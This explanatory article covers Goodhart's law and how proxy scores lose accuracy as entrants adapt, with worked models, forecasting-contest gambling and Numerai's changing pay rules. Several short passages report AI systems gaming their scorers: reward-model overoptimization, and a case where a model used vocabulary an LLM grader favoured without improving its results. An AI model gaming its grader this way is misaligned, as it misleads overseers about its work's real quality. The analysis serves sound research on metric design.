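# How a metric loses accuracy as competitors adapt to it

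## What it means for a score to lose accuracy under competition

A proxy metric is a score used in place of a goal that is harder to measure. Exam marks stand in for learning, citation counts for the worth of research, and benchmark results for the usefulness of an AI model. Such scores are easy to collect and compare, and they often track their goals fairly well when someone first checks them. But when prizes, jobs or sales depend on a score, competitors look for whatever raises it, and some of what they find does nothing for the goal. Economists and social scientists described this problem in the 1970s, and it now affects forecasting tournaments, data-science contests and the training of language models.

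Suppose a city wants its children to read well and sets every school the same reading exam each June. Good reading is the goal, meaning what the organiser (here the city) wants the score to track, and the exam mark is the proxy metric. Each school is an entrant, meaning anyone or anything that receives a score, such as a person, team, company or model. Each year is one round, a cycle in which entrants act, receive their scores and can change what they do. After a few rounds, some schools notice that the exam always takes its passages from the same kind of story, and they drill their pupils on that kind. Their marks rise faster than their pupils' reading improves, so a high mark becomes weaker evidence of good reading. Erosion is this weakening of the link between score and goal when entrants cause it by adapting to the score.

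Saturation differs from erosion. A metric is saturated when the top entrants all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. If every school taught reading so well that all of them averaged 98 out of 100, the exam would be saturated without having eroded. A harder exam would fix saturation, but it would do little about the drilling if the new passages came from the same kind of story.

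### Goodhart and Campbell

The economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, gave the best-known statement of the problem in 1975. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats his original wording, that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase.

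In the original case, which Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?*, he estimated how much money the British public would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The estimates looked stable both for a narrow measure of money and for a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank of England preferred the broad measure and used the work as one argument for lifting its controls on bank lending in 1971. Banks then competed for deposits by offering better rates, and within a couple of years the broad-money relationship had broken down, while the narrow one held. Goodhart saw a similar pattern in most developed countries, where the relationship for the central bank's chosen measure almost always failed worst.

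That comparison between chosen and unchosen measures is the most persuasive part of the story, but it is weak evidence for a law about contests because the banks were not competing to score high on the Bank's preferred measure. Critics blamed loose monetary policy for the breakdown, and Goodhart describes the law as a "jocular footnote".

The social psychologist Donald Campbell, writing in the same decade, came closer to describing competition. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to distort the activity it is supposed to monitor (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). One of his examples was a schools experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors earned their pay from pupils' gains on an achievement test and taught the answers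 to items on the final test. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators under ordinary teaching, and he admitted that most of the evidence for his law was anecdotal.

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into four kinds. In the regressional kind, selecting high scores also selects the error in them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In the extremal kind, selection pushes scores into a range where their old relation to the goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In the causal kind, the organiser's intervention breaks the link between score and goal, as when a teacher simply raises the grades. In the adversarial kind, other agents with their own goals respond to the score, as when people in colonial India supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

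Regressional and extremal failures can arise from selection alone, while adversarial failures require a second party. Entrants who adapt to a score cause adversarial failures even if none of them means any harm, and they may do so through any of the other three mechanisms. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a scorer that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on that score yields longer answers that are no better, which the paper classes as a causal failure. If a company padded its model's answers to raise their score, the failure would be adversarial, but it would still depend on the scorer's preference for length.

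### Selection and adaptation

Selection and adaptation can both make a winning score misleading. Selection means picking the top scorer from a fixed field, while adaptation means that entrants change because of the score. Only adaptation can erode a score's accuracy, but selection inflates winning scores from the first round, so the two are easy to confuse.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how large the effect of selection can be. They had language models propose rewrites of their own instructions in batches of four, and also scored every rewrite on a separate set of 600 questions. When 16 questions decided which rewrite was best, between 1 and 51 per cent of the winner's measured lead over its batch's average was real, depending on the setting, and the rest was luck in which questions came up.

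*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case of adaptation in a working system where a language model graded explanations of defects. After a change to its instructions made the system use vocabulary that the grader scored highly, its pass rate with the grader rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but its precision in identifying defects did not change. The paper also distinguishes adaptation to a fixed scorer from co-adaptation, in which the organiser revises the scorer in response and the entrants then adapt to the revision.

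A small model puts selection and adaptation on one scale. Let each entrant's score be the sum of two parts: quality, which serves the goal, and exploit, which raises the score without serving it. Ten entrants compete and the highest score wins. Both parts vary from entrant to entrant along a normal (bell-shaped) curve, independently of each other. The best of ten random draws from a normal curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected lead over the average entrant is

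1.54 × √(quality SD² + exploit SD²),

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The share of that lead that is quality equals quality's share of the variance, quality SD² / (quality SD² + exploit SD²). Hu and Tang derive the same result for their rewrites. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calls the share the reliability of the score.

Suppose that at the start quality has a standard deviation of 1 and exploit has a standard deviation of 0.5. The winner scores about 1.72 above average, and 80 per cent of that, or 1.38, is quality. After the entrants adapt, quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 and exploit has a standard deviation of 2. The winner now scores about 3.17 above average, but only 0.19 of that is quality. The winner's lead over the average has nearly doubled, while the quality in it has fallen by more than 85 per cent. The middle rows of the table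 change one standard deviation at a time.

| Field | Quality SD | Exploit SD | Winner's score above average | Of which quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 1 | 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| Only exploits spread out | 1 | 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 |
| Only quality narrows | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.54 |
| After adaptation | 0.5 | 2 | 3.17 | 0.19 |

Part of the fall occurs because the best competitor in the last field is less far above average. An organiser who could see quality directly would get a winner 1.54 above average in the first field and 0.77 in the last. Choosing by score gets 89 per cent of that margin before adaptation and 24 per cent after it.

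The spread of quality can narrow when earlier rounds knock out the weak entrants. In Arbuzov's model of peer review, reviewers can agree less about papers that have already passed a screen, because those papers differ less in quality while the reviewers' errors are as large as before. The spread can also narrow as good methods are copied, since the best real technique no longer sets any team apart once every team uses it. Entrants near the limit of what is possible also have little room left to pull ahead.

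The other assumptions also matter. Every figure in the table is a distance from the average entrant, so a trick that adds two points to everyone's score changes none of them. As Arbuzov notes of leaderboards, a bias that lifts every score equally cannot change the winner. It would still mislead anyone who read the score as a level of ability. The average itself may have moved, and the whole field could be better after adaptation than before. It is also doubtful that skill and gains from exploits are independent. They could be negatively correlated, since time spent on exploits is taken from real work, or positively correlated, since the most skilled entrants may also be the best at finding exploits.

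Assuming a normal distribution is the choice most likely to make the metric look better than it is. Under this assumption, a higher score always means higher expected quality, however small the share of the score's variation that comes from quality. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* applies the same model to citations, where the expected worth of the most-cited paper is a fixed fraction of its citation score.

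The same 2026 paper adds that when citations track worth only weakly, most of an extreme citation score is inflation. Errors can distort scores more when they have heavier tails, meaning that huge values are far more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the tail of the error is heavy enough relative to that of the goal, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A record score is then more likely to come from one enormous exploit than from great quality.

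### Why early rounds can look sound

An organiser usually validates a metric on entrants who had no reason to game it. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a statistician fits a prediction rule to honest historical data and publishes it, and later applicants can alter their inputs at a cost. If the cost grows with the square of the alteration, each applicant shifts an input in proportion to its weight in the rule, which inflates the score by the weight squared divided by the cost factor. In the simplest version, every applicant faces the same costs, so all scores rise by the same amount and the statistician can subtract it. If costs differ between applicants, no such correction restores the ranking exactly.

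Differences in effort also explain some of the delay. Entrants with limited time will work on whatever raises their score most easily, and early on that is often real improvement. As the easy improvements run out, exploits that once took too much effort become the easier way to gain points.

Other exploits are easy to use, but nobody has found them yet. Wahi shows this for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and a scorer keeps the highest-rated. If one answer in a thousand triggers a flaw in the scorer, ten tries will expose it about 1 per cent of the time, and a thousand tries about 63 per cent of the time. A check made after ten tries would almost certainly miss the flaw. Human entrants may take a long time to discover an exploit but copy it quickly once someone has, so a metric can stay accurate for several rounds and then fail within one.

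### Clocks and scoring methods

How fast a score loses accuracy depends on the unit used to measure the change. On Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, the natural unit is the submission, because each one returns a score that a team can learn from. Forecasting contests and Numerai, a stock-prediction tournament, are run in rounds, so the round is the unit. Language-model benchmarks and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one, have no common rounds, so the change has to be measured in months.

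Researchers often track a language model's training with KL divergence, which measures, in units called nats, how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as. According to a bound that Wahi cites, picking the best of ten answers moves the output distribution by at most about 1.4 nats, and picking the best of a thousand moves it by at most about 5.9. The different measures of how far adaptation has gone don't convert neatly into one another. Even KL divergence is an imperfect gauge of danger, because a model may need to move only a little to reach an exploit that lies close to where it began.

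Some scores come from a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences and which developers use to score another model's answers during training. A reward model can grade millions of answers that no person will read, but the model being trained can learn to exploit its mistakes. With enough training, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

A hidden test set contains questions whose answers entrants cannot see. Contest organisers often split it, using one part for a public leaderboard during the contest and the other, which gives entrants no feedback, for the final private leaderboard. Hu and Tang found that measuring a reported gain on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

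Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. Suppose the penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70 per cent chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for stating 70 per cent and 0.25 for stating 90 per cent. But if only the top forecaster wins a prize, stating a probability other than one's true belief can give a better chance of winning, even though it worsens the expected score.

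## Forecasting contests that reward rank

Organisers of forecasting contests have had proper scoring rules since the 1950s. These rules make honest forecasting the best strategy only when contestants are trying to maximise their expected score, but most contests give money, a title or a place on a leaderboard to whoever ranks highest. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that organisers have good reasons to do this, because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to administer.

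Some organisers want probabilities accurate enough to act on, while others want to find the best forecaster, perhaps to hire that person. A prize for rank can make the probabilities less accurate and still work reasonably well for finding the best forecaster.

### The Brier score and log loss

These contests mostly use two proper scoring rules, the Brier score and log loss, and a lower score is better under both. Let *q* be the stated probability of an event. The Brier score is the squared penalty from the earlier rain example, which is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not. Some platforms double it. Log loss is −ln *q* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it does not.

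Take a forecaster who believes that the event has probability *p*. The expected Brier score for stating *q* is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right is the uncertainty of the event, which no forecast can reduce. The second is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so an honest forecast gives the best expected score. For log loss, the expected score is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), and its slope in *q* is (*q* − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)). The slope is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the expected score is again lowest when *q* equals *p*.

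The rules differ most in how they treat misplaced certainty. A forecaster who states a probability of 1 for something that then fails to happen gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but an infinite log loss. (Log loss has a separate weakness on Kaggle, where entrants can use the scores they receive to work out hidden answers.)

### What a prize for first place changes

Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters and one event. The first forecaster believes the event has a probability of 0.8, and her rival believes 0.9. If both report honestly, she scores better only when the event does not happen, which she believes has a probability of 0.2. If she instead reports a probability above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 0.8. The table shows her chance of winning and the expected scores for four possible reports.

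| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Chance of beating a rival who states 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.170 | 0.526 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.183 | 0.640 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.200 | infinite | 0.8 |

Both rules still favour 0.8 if she cares about her score, but if she cares only about winning, 0.95 gives her four times the chance. A rival who expects this has a reason to forecast higher too, and then we can't infer much about what either of them believes from their forecasts.

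Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied the general case, in which forecasters care partly about their score and partly about beating someone else. They found that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1. As a result, forecasters whose private beliefs are well calibrated (events they privately rate at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time) can look overconfident. Correcting for the exaggeration requires a good idea of how strongly each forecaster wants to win.

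Having more rivals puts a cautious forecaster at a greater disadvantage. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) imagine an event with a 50 per cent chance of happening. Alice forecasts a probability of 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is exactly right but cannot win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. She would have a 50 per cent chance of winning if she stated 0 or 1 instead.

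### When honest contests pick the wrong winner

Even if nobody games the score, a contest may reward someone other than the most accurate forecaster. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants answering 100 yes-or-no questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. The best contestant knew every probability exactly. The worst missed each one by 0.3, up or down at random, and the rest were spaced evenly between them. The contestant with the lowest total squared error won. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the best contestants never won.

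In the simplest case, every true probability is 0.5. A perfect forecaster states 0.5 each time and scores exactly 25 over 100 questions, whatever the outcomes. A contestant who states 0.4 or 0.6 at random expects a worse score, 26, but with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster about 15 per cent of the time. With hundreds of such contestants, somebody will happen to err toward the actual outcome on most questions, and the winning score will be about 23.

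This is selection without any adaptation, but it makes rank a worse guide to quality than in the earlier model of quality and exploit, where a higher score always meant higher expected quality. In Aldous's simulation, inaccurate contestants fill the top of the table because their scores vary more.

The paradox weakens when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. When Aldous raised the range of errors from 0–0.3 to 0.15–0.45, accurate contestants won more often than inaccurate ones, though less reliably than one might expect. The simulation also assumes that contestants err independently, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong together. There is also some evidence of lasting skill. The Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, moved its top performers into elite teams each year, and its researchers found that these "superforecasters"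 stayed accurate over hundreds of further questions, which luck alone would not produce. Still, the simulation shows that a more variable score helps an entrant who wants to win in a large field.

### March Machine Learning Mania

Kaggle's yearly basketball contest, March Machine Learning Mania, shows what entrants do with that knowledge. It began in 2014 and asks for forecasts of the American college basketball knockout tournament. Its hosts, Glickman and Sonas (2015), explain in *Introduction to the NCAA men’s basketball prediction methods issue* that entrants in the first contest gave a probability for each of the 2,278 possible pairings of 68 teams. The contest ranked entrants by their log loss on only the 63 games played once 64 teams remained.

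All forecasts were due before those games began, so while entries were open, no results existed to leak and entrants had no scores to learn from. This removes two problems common in other Kaggle contests and leaves the prize as the main source of distortion in each yearly round.

The first contest drew about 430 entries and offered $15,000 to the winner. The winners, Lopez and Matthews, describe their method in *Building an NCAA men's basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014). It was fairly simple, blending Las Vegas betting lines with published ratings of team efficiency. To estimate how much luck had helped them, they used all the submitted entries to simulate 10,000 tournaments under several assumptions about the true probabilities. If one of their two entries had contained the exact probability of every game, it would have won between 12 and 16 per cent of the time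 and finished in the top ten a little less than half the time. If the median of all entries had been the true probabilities, each of their entries would have won less than 1 per cent of the time.

The ranking was a weak guide to skill from the first round, before entrants had any history to adapt to, so adaptation doesn't account for all of its weakness. Exact knowledge of the probabilities made a forecaster at least 50 times as likely to win as a random draw would, but 63 games are too few to make the best forecaster a likely winner.

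Entrants soon realized that rewarding rank encourages gambling. In 2015 Juho Kokkala took a published set of forecasts and raised the probability of every Kentucky win to 1. *To Gamble or Not To Gamble, That is the Question* (2016) reports that the unaltered forecasts came 42nd, and that the altered ones would probably have come first or second had Kentucky won the tournament, but Kentucky lost. In *Predicting the NCAA Basketball Tournament for Fun and Profit* (2015), Arfa and Femiano, who came 79th of 341 teams that year, advised others to "gamble more" by adjusting a few games by hand. They said that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done so, which is the pattern to expect if gambling spreads scores out without improving them.

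The 2016 contest paid the top five places, from $10,000 down to $1,000. One entrant simulated the effect of these prizes in *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*. In the simplest version, 900 imaginary competitors all knew the true probabilities and added different amounts of random noise to them. Those who added the least noise had the best average rank. But over 700 simulated tournaments, none of the 88 most accurate competitors won any money, and competitors who added a fair amount of noise won the most on average.

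When the competitors instead pushed all their forecasts toward 0 or 1 by a fixed proportion, the gamblers did badly, and nearly all the money went to those who had changed their forecasts least. Differing from the field seems to matter more than boldness itself. The simulation suggested that exaggeration could help less accurate competitors, but 700 runs is a small sample for an event as rare as a top-five finish.

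Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, did this more systematically and won in 2017 against more than 440 other competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. He built one model of the games and another, trained on entries from 2015, of what rivals would submit. He then simulated 10,000 leaderboards to find which pair of entries finished in the top five most often. Landgraf told Kaggle that submitting the honest average forecast would have given him a 15 per cent chance of a top-five place, compared with 25 per cent for the chosen pair. Part of the gain may come from having a second entry, since the 15 per cent figure appears to describe only one.

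The distortion in any single forecast was probably modest, because Landgraf drew the candidate entries from the range of probabilities that were plausible under the game model, then kept the pair that suited the expected field. The organiser also loses when skilled entrants spend time predicting their rivals instead of basketball, a problem that Witkowski and colleagues stress.

Kaggle was still using log loss when it ran the contest with the college sports association, as Google's *One Shining AI Moment* records, but by 2023 it had switched to the Brier score. The switch made it safer to gamble by stating a more extreme probability than one believes. Suppose an entrant believes that a team has a 70 per cent chance of winning but states 100 per cent. If the team loses, the Brier score for that game is 1 instead of 0.49, which adds less than 0.01 to an average over 63 games. Under log loss,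 the same mistake could ruin the entry.

Entrants continued to gamble. *The Competition*, a set of class notes written before the 2024 contest, includes code for declaring South Florida certain to beat Marquette. In *NCAA Basketball March Mania 2023*, an entrant describes overriding some forecasts by hand "to polarize" them. In 2024 Kaggle asked for brackets of predicted winners instead of probabilities, but it had returned to probabilities and the Brier score by 2025.

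By 2026 the contest had 3,485 entries. *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* (2026), written by an entrant, credits a 21st-place finish partly to leaving the model's forecasts unchanged, and argues that any manual adjustment makes the Brier score worse on average. This is correct if the model's probabilities are the best available, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. But it does not show that submitting honest forecasts gives the best chance of a prize, and one good finish is little evidence either way.

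These accounts show that entrants were forcing results by the second contest and still doing so in the tenth year, but not that the practice became more common. Winning scores can't show this either, because they depend heavily on how many favourites happened to lose. The winner's log loss was 0.530 in 2014 and 0.439 in 2015. Counting the forecasts at or near 0 and 1 in each year's submissions would be a better test. The growth of the field has strengthened the motive to force results, because an honest entry has to beat more rivals' lucky scores.

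### Metaculus and Good Judgment Open

Public forecasting platforms run all year and cover elections, wars, disease and technology. Their organisers mostly want accurate probabilities, but they also publish rankings. The company behind Good Judgment Open recruits its "Superforecasters" from the top 2 per cent of its ranking.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open was not proper. In some situations, a forecaster with correct beliefs could improve their expected score by entering a much higher probability than they believed. The same was true of CSET-Foretell, a platform for questions about technology and security that used the same software. Because the flaw was in the scoring rule itself, the feedback would have misled even forecasters with no interest in rank.

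Letting forecasters choose their questions creates another problem, even when the score for each question is proper. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.16 and knows the exact probability, *p*, of the next event. Stating *p* gives an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is worse than 0.16 whenever *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8. A forecaster who wants to protect the average has a reason to skip every question in that range, though those may be the ones on which users most need help.

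Platforms can compare each forecaster with others on the same question, so that hard questions no longer count against those who attempt them. But adding up these relative scores rewards copying. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and a newcomer who knows nothing about the subject enters their average, 0.4. If the event happens, the first two have squared errors of 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while the newcomer's is 0.36. If it does not happen, their average is 0.20 and the newcomer's error is 0.16. The newcomer beats their average by 0.04 either way. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the average forecast never does worse than the average forecaster and does better whenever people disagree.

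Metaculus rewarded volume more directly at the time. Its points system generally took points away only from forecasters who were both confident and wrong, so forecasters gained by answering as many questions as possible, and a high rank partly reflected persistence. One of the two authors, then among the site's top 50 forecasters, thought someone could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the community median without any thought. The two also found that at least one of the top ten had a worse record per question than the community forecast.

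Copying does some harm to the forecasts themselves. When many people enter the community's number and never update it, their old entries hold the average back after new information arrives. But a newcomer who starts from the median and adjusts it slightly may improve the crowd's forecast, and will get a lot of practice. Sempere and Lawsen do not measure how many people copied, so it is unclear how much harm copying did.

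Relative scoring also gives forecasters a reason to withhold information. Sempere and Lawsen observed that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open had blank comments, perhaps for this reason, although writing an explanation also takes effort. They did not think deliberate misinformation was an urgent problem on these platforms, but warned that it could become one as the stakes grow. They cited PredictIt, a political betting market where participants have sometimes created fake polls.

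### Whether more questions restore honesty

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding more questions to a contest does not always remove these problems. The usual defence of ranking assumes that it does, because with enough questions luck averages out, the most accurate forecaster wins, and tricks that worsen the expected score no longer help anyone win.

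Their counterexample has one expert and any number of uninformed rivals. Every question has a favourite with a 90 per cent chance of winning. The expert knows which side that is, while the rivals always state 50 per cent. The expert does better by stating 70 per cent than by staying close to 90. If the favourites win about as often as they should, either forecast beats the rivals. If unusually many favourites lose, an expert who stated 90 per cent can fall behind the rivals, while one who stated 70 per cent stays ahead through more losses. The paper calls this strategy hedging and proves that the incentive to hedge persists however many questions there are.

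But the incentive may be very weak. In a contest with 32 such questions, an honest expert loses only if ten or more favourites fail, which happens about once in 1,200 contests. An expert who hedges loses less than once in 100,000. Hedging therefore raises the chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and even a small wish to be accurate could outweigh that. The result refutes the claim that more questions must produce honest reports, but it is weaker evidence that real experts with a large lead will misreport.

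Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will both report nearly what they believe if each thinks the contest is open (a chance of winning between roughly 20 and 80 per cent) and there is enough uncertainty about the scores. Under these conditions, a slightly better score raises the chance of winning roughly in proportion, so maximising one is close to maximising the other. Halving the guaranteed limit on misreporting takes about sixteen times as many questions. But more questions also widen the score gap between forecasters of unequal skill, until the contest is no longer open and the guarantee no longer applies.

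The motive to exaggerate returns in large fields, because someone in a group of ten good forecasters has to beat the luckiest of the other nine. Monroe and colleagues expect this to be the common case and note that it fits what contest winners have said about their methods. They suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, since people can hedge or gamble sensibly only if they know where they stand. They also conjecture that, with enough questions, the contestant with the highest total score still tends to be one of the best forecasters, even when the forecasts are distorted. If so, such a contest might be good enough for recruiting forecasters, although a government should not rely on it for probabilities.

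### Lotteries and their price

Organisers can restore the incentive to be honest by choosing the winner partly at random. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can make honesty strictly best for everyone. A fixed rule has a finite number of possible results, but a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do exactly as well as the true one.

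Their remedy is a lottery called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting. Each of *n* forecasters starts with a 1/*n* chance of the prize. The lottery then raises or lowers that chance by 1/*n* times the difference between the forecaster's own score and the average score of the others. The score here is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Because the chance of winning now rises linearly with a proper score, the forecast that maximizes a forecaster's expected score also maximizes their chance of winning.

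In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster estimates that she has a 50.5 per cent chance of winning if she is honest and a 49.4 per cent chance if she states 0.95, so she no longer gains by exaggerating. But the lottery favours better forecasters only slightly, and everyone's chance stays close to equal. In a field the size of the 2017 basketball contest, the best forecaster could never have more than about a half per cent chance.

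A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. It almost always picks the most accurate forecaster if there are enough independent questions, but it can need a very large number of them. If one of 100 forecasters is always right and the rest are always wrong, the perfect forecaster has only a 2 per cent chance of winning each lottery, and each of the others has just under a 1 per cent chance. In a short contest, one of the other 99 is likely to win more lotteries by luck.

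Frongillo and colleagues calculated that the number of questions I-ELF needs grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters. If forecasters report honestly, picking the one with the highest score needs a number of questions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters. For 100 forecasters and a permitted shortfall in accuracy of 0.1, the formulas give roughly 46,000 questions for I-ELF and 460 for picking the highest score, ignoring constants. Even a shortfall of 0.1 is a loose standard, because it is an average squared error. Compared with a perfect forecaster, someone who was wrong by 0.3 on every question would still pass.

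They also found a compromise that needs fewer questions, borrowed from algorithms that learn which of several experts to follow. It ensures that a small change in one forecast only slightly changes the chance of winning. Forecasters may still misreport a little, but reporting anything beyond a set distance from their true belief is a losing strategy. The number of questions needed then grows at the same rate as if everyone were honest. Frongillo and colleagues compare these requirements with the 2,278 forecasts in each basketball entry. However, only 63 of those forecasts were scored, so no method could have identified the best entrant with much confidence.

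Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no strictly honest contest can always favour the more accurate forecaster if accuracy is measured by a score with unlimited penalties. Log loss is such a score, while penalties under the Brier score are limited. Kaggle could therefore have run an honest lottery on the Brier score, which it used in 2023, but not on log loss, which it used in 2014.

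### Averages of exaggerated forecasts

An organiser who wants a single probability from a crowd may not mind some exaggeration. According to Witkowski and colleagues, a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl and others showed that a simple average of forecasts can be more accurate when forecasters compete than when they report honestly. In the paper's model, forecasters share some evidence and each also has some private evidence.

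A likely reason is that simple averages of forecasts are not extreme enough. Suppose two people start at 50 per cent, and each sees an independent piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 70 per cent. Someone who had seen both pieces would forecast about 84 per cent, but the average of the two honest forecasts is 70. If both people had exaggerated to 84, their average would have matched the forecast based on all the evidence.

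That is a weak argument for rewarding rank, because the organiser can make the same correction without distorting anyone's forecast. Witkowski and colleagues point out that methods that push the average toward the extremes consistently beat simple averaging in practice, and can make use of honest reports. An organiser can also pay people for what they add to the pooled forecast, as the stock-prediction tournament Numerai has tried to do. Entries like Landgraf's would be harder to correct afterwards, because he adjusted them using a private guess about what everyone else would submit.

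## Numerai: a stock-prediction tournament that keeps changing its pay rule

Numerai is a hedge fund that gets its stock predictions from a public tournament. In *Super Intelligence for The Stock Market* (2016), Numerai explained that it would combine the entrants' models rather than pick a winner, because no single model was better than all of them combined. The fund's returns are the goal, and the score that determines each entrant's pay is the proxy metric. Numerai has changed its pay rule at least eleven times since 2016, sometimes because entrants gamed it but more often because it rewarded the wrong thing.

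### How the tournament works

Entrants download historical data about stocks, train a model on it and submit predictions for current stocks. For years Numerai disguised the data so that entrants could not tell which companies they were predicting. It has partly stopped doing so. The data it released on 16 October 2026 includes real stock identifiers, as Numerai's *v6.0 Dataset* (2026) shows. Entrants predict what Numerai calls the target, a processed measure of each stock's later returns. Nobody can leak the answers because they do not exist yet. A final score now takes about 12 weeks, according to Numerai's *Scoring*.

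Entrants can also stake NMR, Numerai's own cryptocurrency, on their models. According to Numerai's *Staking*, a positive score earns more NMR, while after a negative score Numerai destroys, or "burns", part of the stake. The fund trades on the meta-model, an average of the staked entries weighted by stake. Unstaked entries receive scores but don't influence the fund. Numerai reasons that anyone can be right by luck, but people who risk money on their predictions probably believe in them.

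The table lists the main pay rules. CORR is an entry's correlation with the target. MMC (meta-model contribution) and TC (True Contribution) measure what an entry adds to everyone else's entries.

| Start | Pay rule | Apparent reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Log loss, plus a title for originality | First known rule |
| June 2017 | Log loss, with stakes that Numerai can burn | Probably gaming |
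| July 2019 | CORR | Probably poor fit with the fund's needs |
| About November 2019 | CORR, plus a leaderboard bonus | Partly to attract entrants |
| May 2020 | Choice of CORR or 2 × MMC | Poor design and gaming |
| July 2020 | Choice of CORR or CORR + MMC | Poor design of the May rule |
| September 2020 | Leaderboard bonus ends | Gaming and cost, in unknown proportions |
| April 2022 | 0 or 1 × CORR, plus 0, 1 or 2 × TC | Poor fit with the fund's portfolio |
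| January 2024 | 0.5 CORR + 2 MMC | Poor design, exposed by a bad year |
| January 2026 | 0.75 CORR + 2.25 MMC, new target | Unclear |
| August 2026 | 3 CORR + 15 MMC, over 60 trading days | New staking system; otherwise unclear |
| November 2026 | 8 NCORR + 32 NMMC (neutralised scores) | Shared risks in entrants' predictions |

Numerai changes its tournament so often that it is hard to measure how much accuracy its metrics lose as entrants adapt. *Analysis of Numerai Changing Data and Staking Rules* (2024), by an outside observer, notes that since 2022 the tournament had never gone four quarters without a change to its data or staking rules. The observer could not determine how the changes affected the fund, because Numerai does not publish the fund's performance. Most of the evidence therefore comes from Numerai's explanations and entrants' complaints, and both sides had money at stake.

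### Random entries and the first stakes

The earliest rule paid bitcoin for a low log loss. An entrant who joined in August 2016 recalled in *How was the tournament at the beginning of numerai?* that a bad entry cost nothing, so some people uploaded thousands of random predictions. Each random set had a chance of winning, and the luckiest of several thousand would look skilled. Numerai allowed one account per person, but many people broke this rule, and finding and removing groups of connected accounts took a lot of time.

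Staking meant that each entry put money at risk. In a February 2017 white paper, Numerai described an auction in which entrants stated how much NMR they would risk to win one dollar, and the most confident ranked first. A model performed well if its log loss was below about 0.693, the score for predicting 50 per cent every time. NMR launched in June 2017, after the white paper. The timing suggests that the random entries were one reason for staking, but Numerai could also learn from the auction which models their makers trusted.

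Numerai had other defences at the time. To qualify for pay, an entry had to be sufficiently different from those already submitted. FastML's *Revisiting Numerai* reports that entrants rushed to submit as soon as new data came out. A batch of simple linear models took about ten seconds to fit, so those with the fastest internet connections won. The rule was meant to encourage new ideas but partly rewarded speed, although most entrants still managed to submit something original.

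There is some evidence that staking improves the meta-model. In February 2025, Numerai wrote in *Using the SWMM for MMC* that the stake-weighted average correlated better with the target than the unweighted average did in all its tournaments. This could be because people stake more on better models, or because winning stakes grow while losing ones shrink.

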